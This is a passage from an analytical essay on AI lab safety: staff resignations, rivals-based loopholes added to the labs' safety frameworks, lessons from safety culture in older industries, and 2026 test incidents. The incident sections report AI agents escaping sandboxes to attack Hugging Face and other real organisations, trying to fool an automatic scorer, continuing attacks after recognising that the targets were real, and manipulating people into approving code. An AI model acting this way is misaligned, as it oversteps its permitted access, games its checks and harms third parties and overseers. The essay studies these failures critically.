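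Korbak and colleagues' complaint about unclear rules is strong even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them. Researchers who work with outside evaluators have to share some information, and those who do not know the limit will probably share less than OpenAI would allow. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues asked for written rules on what researchers may share. They also asked the company to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.

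### How much a resignation proves

Safety staff who resign in public are not representative of safety staff as a whole, because fairly satisfied employees do not usually write essays about their jobs and many unhappy ones leave for better-paid work without explaining why. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to 16. OpenAI has the figures for its other research teams over the same period but has not published them. The drop would be alarming if those teams had lost a tenth of their people, but much less so if they had lost a third.

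Staff who leave often also have something to gain. Benton moved to an organisation whose work matters more if people distrust the laboratories, and Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone. Moral conviction can also distort a person's account, because anyone who has given up a career over a danger has a reason to keep believing the danger is real.

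Giving up money makes a warning more credible. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his wealth, and Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned equity in OpenAI, a competitor he had criticised in the same posts. These sacrifices are good evidence that both men were sincere, but they could still be wrong about where AI is going.

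It matters more whether the person saw something that others can check. Leike ran the team that he said had too few chips, and others could check his claim against OpenAI's records. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He worked on pretraining (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*) and told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected that the pressure to race would lead to cut corners. His resignation is therefore evidence of what a well-informed employee feared, but little evidence of how carefully Anthropic had tested its models. Robinson's complaint about his colleagues' experience falls between these two. He wrote that he never met anyone at OpenAI who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, which is first-hand evidence, but only about the people he met.

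Employees who stay are a selected group too. They may own shares and may have learned to choose their words carefully to keep their influence. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) quotes a financial adviser saying that even engineers with a lot of equity often worry that their good fortune might not last. Employees' reassurances about their own company are therefore weak evidence, much weaker than criticism from employees such as Hubinger. For the same reason, the July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 laboratory employees called for tools to slow AI development is probably better evidence of staff opinion than any single resignation.

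### Leaving or staying

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make today's models possible, has urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier laboratories. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warns about motivated reasoning. For years he told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time, because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved.

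Bengio concedes that staff have real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that the public does not have. He is also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, so he has an interest in persuading people to leave. Canada and Germany have promised LawZero more than $200 million, and people who leave could continue their research there.

Those who stay can argue that less careful people will replace them if they leave. Benton writes that many of his former colleagues feel caught between this possibility and the fear of taking part in enormous harm. Axios notes that frequent departures also damage research that depends on trust and on people who know a system's history. If Korbak had left before Astra, OpenAI would have had one fewer person able to explain why its models were becoming harder to monitor.

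The argument about replacement is stronger for some jobs than for others. A company loses some of its caution when a safety researcher leaves, and her successor may care less about safety. Losing a pretraining researcher like Coxon slows the company somewhat, even if it soon hires somebody else. Bengio's advice therefore seems most convincing for people who mainly work on making models more powerful, including those who hope to influence safety from that position.

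Whether safety staff should stay at a lab depends largely on whether they can change anything there. A researcher who has delayed a launch or got a dangerous fault fixed has a good reason to stay. Robinson wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for bigger changes, but that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time even to consider them. Someone with so little time to pursue changes may do more good at METR or a regulator, although outside evaluators still depend on the companies for access.

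Employees who resign individually also make little use of their collective power. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back by threatening to move to Microsoft. Staff who made a similar threat over an unsafe release would risk their shares and need another employer willing to hire hundreds of them without asking them to build the same thing.

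## How written safety promises are revised

Staff who object to a release are in a stronger position if it would break a written promise by their company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. All three have since rewritten their frameworks, and their strictest promises now depend partly on what competitors do.

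### How a framework works

A framework combines a threshold, a test, a safeguard and a fallback. The threshold describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. The company tests new models for that ability and must put a particular safeguard in place if a model might have it. The fallback is the rule for when the safeguard is not ready, and it usually involves waiting.

Anthropic went through most of these steps with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A model would cross its biological weapons threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon. In one test, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring one, and those with Claude's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet, according to the model's system card. Anthropic could not tell whether the model had crossed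 the threshold, so it acted as if it had.

That meant applying the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. They include classifiers, which are smaller AI programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and rewards for outsiders who find "jailbreaks", or ways round the restrictions. ASL-3 also requires precautions against theft of the model's parameters, because a thief could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic had the safeguards ready and released the model. Without them, it would have had to wait or find an equally protective substitute, because it had promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

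Anthropic had relaxed one of the requirements eight days before the release. ASL-3 had covered theft by all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that would-be poisoners were more likely to get help through a jailbreak than from a stolen model. This is plausible, but less convincing because the company was about to apply the rule for the first time.

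### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known part of Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, was a promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

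The second version, in October 2024, contained a much wider exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, provided that it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate. According to the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), the company also admitted some small lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days late. It extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed work.

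Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plans include the ASL-3 protections against biological weapons. Many of the stricter measures for more capable models are industry recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

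Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay if its rivals are close behind and careless, which is the situation its founders most feared.

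Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests were less decisive than it had expected. Claude could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not confidently say it was safe, but the results did not prove it was dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that a stronger model was available before they finished. The federal government had also done little about AI safety, and some precautions Anthropic had envisaged for later models might be impossible for one company to take alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

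The new policy is stricter in some respects. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that competitors already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This gives the trust a power it does not ordinarily have, although the board can change the policy after only consulting the trust. An April revision also let the trust request outside reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers.

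### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this rule with one that allowed it to release a model with "high" capabilities if safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The new rule is not necessarily weaker, since good safeguards could also have lowered a model's rating under the old one. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and said other policies would cover it.

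In the most disputed addition, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that adjusting did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI would judge most of this itself, but outsiders would at least learn from the announcement that it was using the clause.

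OpenAI argued that a rival's unsafe release could raise the background danger so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. Two months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had said more generally that the revision would reflect what it had learned over the past year. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism, and The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports of much shorter safety reviews.

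Google DeepMind had made a similar change in February 2025. In its original framework, from May 2024, the company said that if safeguards were not ready, it would put the model on hold or take further steps to keep it from becoming dangerous without them. In the new version, its response "may" involve a hold. Google also described its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. It argued that the precautions would protect society only if all relevant companies took them. In September 2025 it expanded the framework to cover harmful manipulation and some risky uses of models inside the company.

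| Clause | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: safeguards not ready | 2023: pause training | 2026: delay only with a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards |
| Anthropic: standard for future models | 2023: a list of controls for each level | 2026: a strong argument that the risk is contained |
| OpenAI: models it may release | 2023: "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | 2025: "high" capability, if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
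| OpenAI: a rival's unsafe release | 2023: no provision | 2025: may adjust its requirements, on conditions |
| Google DeepMind: safeguards not ready | 2024: hold the model or take further steps | 2025: may hold the model |
| Google DeepMind: rivals without similar rules | 2024: no provision | 2025: may not follow all of its own |

The exceptions tied to rivals' conduct spread much as the frameworks had. Anthropic included one in a footnote in October 2024, and Google and OpenAI added their own within about six months. A race to the top can evidently spread loopholes as well as rules, although the companies faced the same competition and may not have copied one another.

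### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic had always called its policy a living document, and its board approved the new version under the procedure for changing it, so the company broke no procedural rule. But people had relied on the promise to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider laboratories' safety commitments worthless.

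The most prominent criticism in the week of Anthropic's stock-market listing was a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

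Some of the signers were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they probably objected to hypocrisy more than to the loss of a pause. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised Anthropic's competitor xAI. But anyone can check the complaint about the pause by comparing the two versions of the policy.

Critics mainly argue that a promise to stop is useful only if it holds when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic withdrew its promise before anyone could see whether the company would keep it. It wrote in the new policy that the situation it was worried about, in which it paused while less careful companies carried on, had "not yet arisen". Defenders can fairly answer that announcing the change in advance was more honest than waiting for a dangerous result and then finding an excuse.

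Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change. A company that breaks its framework can face a fine, but it can weaken the framework if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic meets the state's requirements through a separate document, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law.

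### Ignorance and the lone pause

Defenders of the revisions say the companies wrote their early rules before they understood the problem. In 2023 language models were mostly chatbots, and Anthropic deliberately left its highest safety levels largely undefined. That is a good reason to change tests and lists of controls but a poor one to drop the promise to pause, because uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous usually favours waiting. Competition was not new either, since OpenAI was already well ahead of Anthropic when Anthropic made the promise in 2023.

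The decision to drop the pause therefore rests mainly on the argument that a careful company should not stop alone. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance. *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic repeated the argument in June, while calling for a way to pause AI development if systems began improving themselves too quickly for society to cope.

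How convincing this is depends on the danger. A terrorist needs only one badly guarded model, so if a rival already offers one, Anthropic's classifiers will prevent fewer attacks. But if a laboratory might lose control of its own model, that danger is just as large when its rivals are careless. If five laboratories each had an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster this way, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.6%. If one laboratory stopped and the others carried on as before, the chance would fall to 7.8%, a reduction of almost a fifth. One laboratory's restraint also helped in Gan's model of the race, where it achieved about a quarter of what a common rule would.

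The argument also gives companies an incentive to see their rivals as careless. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have to judge whether the others' safeguards are good enough, usually from incomplete information, and a company that judges them inadequate is freer to proceed.

Events in November 2026 might have tested the old promise. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 9 November the company said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met this threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

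Under the 2025 policy, a model that accelerated research roughly this much would have required security strong enough to resist theft by foreign states. That requirement might not have applied yet, because it depended on what a particular model could do. Under version 3.0, reaching the threshold forces a delay only in the two situations involving rivals.

Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. It had clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also voluntarily wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help make later models more capable. Amodei wants a longer wait for the whole industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

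In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not. Investors did not punish Anthropic for pausing the release of its next model; its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposes a harder test, which is whether the authority to pause would survive a missed revenue target.

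### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic kept a different promise in the same week it dropped the pause. Its contract with the US Department of War, worth up to $200 million, let the military use Claude on classified networks. Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted permission for all lawful uses. It said it did not intend either use, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

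On 24 February 2026, the day the new Responsible Scaling Policy took effect, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until that Friday to agree. On Thursday, Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede". President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. This threatened Anthropic's business well beyond the one contract, because companies that worked for the military might have had to stop using Claude.

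Anthropic sued the government in March. Its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by up to several billion dollars. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures and called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning that they appeared to punish the company for its speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. These were early rulings on what the government could do to Anthropic, and neither would have stopped the company from giving up its limits.

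OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's deadline. Altman said it included the same two principles, but the contract allowed all lawful uses and relied largely on existing law and policy, which the government can change. OpenAI argued it had additional protection because its models would run on its own cloud, with its safeguards and staff involved. After strong criticism, Altman admitted the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and the two sides added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

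This refusal is the best evidence that an AI company will keep a promise at serious cost. Anthropic's executives could not know in February how fast revenue would grow, or that the publicity would help make Claude the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Refusing also handed the work to a competitor with looser terms. The executives could have argued that a careful supplier should stay involved, but they did not accept that reasoning here, although they had just applied it to the pause.

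But the refusal is weak evidence that Anthropic would stop building a dangerous model. Turning down a customer cost money without slowing its research, whereas Anthropic could lose its place at the frontier during a long pause. The military's request was also easy to recognise, while a decision to pause depends on ambiguous tests that Anthropic interprets itself. And the limits on Claude restricted a customer rather than Anthropic. The Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to remove them, which turned the decision into a public confrontation, whereas Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to remove the promise to pause.

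## Safety culture: what it means, how it is graded and what accidents reveal

A company can keep every promise in its safety framework and still be careless, because the framework covers only a few of the decisions its staff make each week. Engineers also decide whether an odd alert is worth waking a colleague for, or whether a test can run unattended all weekend. The habits and priorities behind such choices make up a company's safety culture. Other industries have studied their own safety cultures for decades, usually in response to disasters.

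### What older industries learned

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. After the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency used it to explain why the plant's operators had switched off safety systems to carry out a test. In 1991 they defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give nuclear safety the attention it deserves "as an overriding priority". A manager who fairly balances safety against output does not meet this standard. In 1992 the advisers revised their view of Chernobyl and put more weight on dangerous flaws in the reactor's design, which nobody had properly explained to the operators, so the case also shows that blaming people's attitudes can distract from bad engineering.

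In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began asking why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They studied air traffic control, nuclear power and US Navy aircraft carriers, and such organisations became known as high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could stop a landing that looked unsafe. In one well-known case, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Officers sent the aircraft already in the air to bases on land while the crew searched. The search was expensive, but the officers formally commended him the next day, and the other sailors saw that he was commended for reporting his mistake.

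The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation can lose this habit without anyone deciding to. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, after a rubber O-ring seal failed in cold weather. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that people in several teams at NASA and its contractors already knew about the danger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan traced the problem back to 1981, when engineers first found seal damage that their design did not allow for. They studied the damage, judged it tolerable and flew again. Each safe return made the next damaged seal look more normal, which Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at one contractor advised against flying in such cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the engineers'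 own managers overruled them. Vaughan found that these managers had mostly followed the rules.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described the pressure behind such changes in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's work as moving around in a space bounded by bankruptcy, unmanageable workloads and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for quicker ways of working to avoid exhaustion. Both tend to push the work towards the accident boundary, which people often cannot see until they cross it. Rasmussen's example was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Separate groups had made decisions about timetables, loading and the crew's duties, and none of them could see the combined effect.

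### What applies to AI companies

Much of this applies to AI companies with little change. Kroll and colleagues list conditions that preceded earlier disasters, including constant rush, weak internal controls and reluctance to hear bad news, and they consider these conditions widespread in information technology. They recommend senior safety posts, honest reviews of near misses and tolerance for "curmudgeons", people who keep finding fault with a plan.

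They also argue that good test results do not establish that a model is safe, because accidents often come from the way sound parts interact. Boeing, for example, told regulators that a new system in its 737 MAX 8 had already worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in ways pilots did not know about, and two of the aircraft crashed.

Other lessons depend on conditions that AI laboratories lack. An aircraft carrier's crew improves by landing aircraft thousands of times, whereas a laboratory's next model may behave unlike anything its staff have handled. Reactor operators work with well-understood physics, but nobody can yet explain most of what happens inside a large model. An advanced AI system might also hide a dangerous ability during a test, while an O-ring behaves the same whether or not an engineer is inspecting it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in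 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, raise the possibility of hidden abilities and add that older industries improved gradually by learning from accidents. A laboratory could not do the same if its first serious accident were irreversible.

Kroll and colleagues dismiss this kind of argument. They regard existential risk from future AI as speculative and think that treating AI as completely new has led people to ignore methods that work. The two positions can still be combined. A laboratory that ignores alerts would probably also handle a deceptive model badly, but good reporting habits alone would not reveal that a model was deceptive.

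### How outsiders grade the companies

People who rate AI laboratories mostly have to rely on what the companies publish, whereas an inspector can watch a power station's staff at work. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it.

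Anthropic scored highest, with 34% for the 2025 version of its policy, which still contained the promise to pause. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard was deliberately high. But a company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better by copying what others have already committed to.

Three of the criteria concern culture: leaders' stated commitment to managing risk, everyday risk awareness, and whether staff can speak up. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on everyday risk awareness. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest there, with 75%, because its framework mentions safety drills and making risk part of engineers' daily work. Anthropic scored 50% for its compulsory training in information security. On whether staff can speak up, Anthropic scored 90% for anonymous reporting,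 protection from retaliation and a promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns, while OpenAI scored 25%.

xAI shows how little such scores may reveal about conduct. It scored 50% for everyday risk awareness and 75% for speaking up, well above most of the twelve. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Stelling and colleagues also note that a draft of xAI's framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final version, published in August 2025, no longer contained them.

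The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators. They based the grades on company documents, test results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

| Company | Framework study: overall | Framework study: governance | Safety Index: overall | Safety Index: governance | Safety Index: existential safety |
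|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C− | D |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ | F |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F | F |

The index comes closer to measuring conduct, because its indicators include safety incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. Meta, for instance, has a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper but lost marks for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. But the index relies mainly on what companies disclose, and the institute says it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The institute also acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure. Some indicators reflect the institute's own campaigns. Companies get credit for endorsing a statement it organised in October 2025, which opposes building superintelligence until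 scientists agree that it is safe.

The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad tests and its work with outside testers. When the expert panel received its evidence on 3 June, AI agents inside OpenAI had been leaving one another unauthorised messages for three weeks. One of the company's teams had noticed, but the panel could not have known about it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

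The messages came from agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. In July, OpenAI was testing how well such agents could break into computer systems. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Instead, they shared discoveries, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine part of the record. They counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages and 700 that had joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also broke into OpenAI's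 own systems.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Staff on call traced it to the agents and decided that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, the security team opened an incident. It rebuilt the service, and testing resumed.

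The main attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and the company announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had leaked. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

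OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives both technical and organisational causes for the incident. During training, some agents had received rewards for cheating, which made them more likely to cheat again. They also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

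OpenAI says a main reason for the attack was that the agents were looking for answers online. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI also describes the agents' concern about the scorer, but says its own scorer never made the check they were guarding against, so the attack gained them nothing.

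The organisational causes are more relevant to safety culture. OpenAI already had software that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had also left out safeguards included in customers' versions, to measure the models' full abilities. In a later experiment, the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. What one team had seen in May did not reach the leaders who handled the 5 July incident, at least not in a form that made its importance clear.

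This resembles Challenger in that people in one part of the organisation had seen the warning signs, but the decision-makers did not understand them. The choice to carry on after the alert of 27 June also looks like the start of normalised deviance, though Vaughan described years of accepted damage, and one decision by on-call staff is weak evidence of a habit. It would help to know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had dismissed that spring, and why.

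The outside investigation could not settle this because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to cover only 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI. The company was fairly frank about them, writing that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". But it did not publish its instructions to the agents, which would help outsiders judge how far the test had encouraged them.

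Besides pausing some training, OpenAI now requires monitoring for tests and training in which its stronger models use tools. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and training models to stop and report when a task seems impossible. These changes address the causes OpenAI found, but researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

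Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI is still spending more than $500,000 a day searching records of its agents' activity for other cases, and that the company has notified a sixth Australian government website.

### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. PBS reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, and two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded within an hour.

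The main cause was a simple misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner Irregular, which builds cybersecurity tests, about whether the test environment had internet access. It did, so when Claude searched for its fictional target, it found real computers. Neither company realised this until Anthropic's review in late July, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*.

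Anthropic said its models had not intentionally tried to escape, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. That is an important difference from OpenAI's case, but it doesn't excuse everything the models did. IntelliNews reported that Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the system was real, while an internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The misunderstanding with Irregular explains how Claude reached strangers' computers, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after realising this.

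Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and told the three organisations four days later. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also lists stronger security, organisational changes and a temporary halt in training. The training halt may be an error, since Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary.

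Anthropic deserves credit for searching so many records and publishing what it found. But it searched only after a competitor's accident, and its models had been getting into other people's systems since April. A company that never searched would disclose fewer incidents, so counting disclosed incidents is a poor way to compare safety cultures. Meta has also said that one or more of its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reported.

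### The British government's test

The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, tests frontier models for the government. On the morning of 28 July 2026, its security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the AI agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. They declared a security incident and stopped all related tests.

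The institute ran the same hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, the agent also tried to manipulate people into approving its code. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reported that the institute knew of no real-world harm but called what happened "a serious security incident".

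The test conditions contributed to the unauthorised actions. The agents had internet access, and the institute had switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, so members of the public would not have been using the models in this form. Mythos 5's large share of these actions suggests that the choice of model also mattered, but how much it mattered depends on how many of the 122 runs used Mythos 5.

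The institute caught its agent much more quickly than OpenAI or Anthropic caught theirs, which suggests that live monitoring works when somebody is responsible for responding to it. Its experience also complicates the idea that commercial pressure causes these accidents. The institute sells no models and has no competitors, yet it too gave a capable hacking agent a route to strangers' computers. It may have underestimated what the models would do, as the two companies did.

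### Learning from failure

When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, he cited the Hugging Face attack and criticised the company's practice of improving safeguards after release, which it calls "iterative deployment". He wrote that this practice "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He wants AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

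Altman had already made OpenAI's case for gradual release before the dispute, in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). He argued that a gradual transition to more powerful AI is better than a sudden one because people and governments have time to adapt, and OpenAI can learn from each release while the stakes are fairly low. A laboratory that worked in secret for years and then released something far more powerful would give everyone less warning and would probably have missed faults that only ordinary users reveal.

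Robinson is right that repeated risks add up. If each of 20 releases has a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one serious failure is 64%. But more planning would only lower the 5%, not eliminate it. The industries he admires also learned by failing, and Kroll and colleagues quote an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood".

The more important question is how much damage a failure does before anyone can correct it. Tests missed GPT-4o's flattery, but it came to light after release and OpenAI withdrew the update. Nobody can withdraw a stolen model or a virus made with a model's help. Gradual release therefore works best for faults that are common, visible and reversible, but people who worry about existential risk have other kinds in mind.

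The accidents of July 2026 do not fit this argument well, since all of them happened in tests and slower releases would not have prevented them. OpenAI already had safeguards that made its customers' versions much safer, but it did not use them, or an adequate substitute, when testing its most capable models. This was partly a failure to apply what it had learned. It also shows a limitation of iterative deployment, because customers can only reveal faults in models they use, and a laboratory's strongest models are often unreleased.

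The examples so far fit Robinson's claim that the failures are growing, since a chatbot telling a columnist to leave his wife did far less damage than agents breaking into another company's servers. But a few well-known cases cannot establish a trend, especially now that companies are looking harder for incidents.

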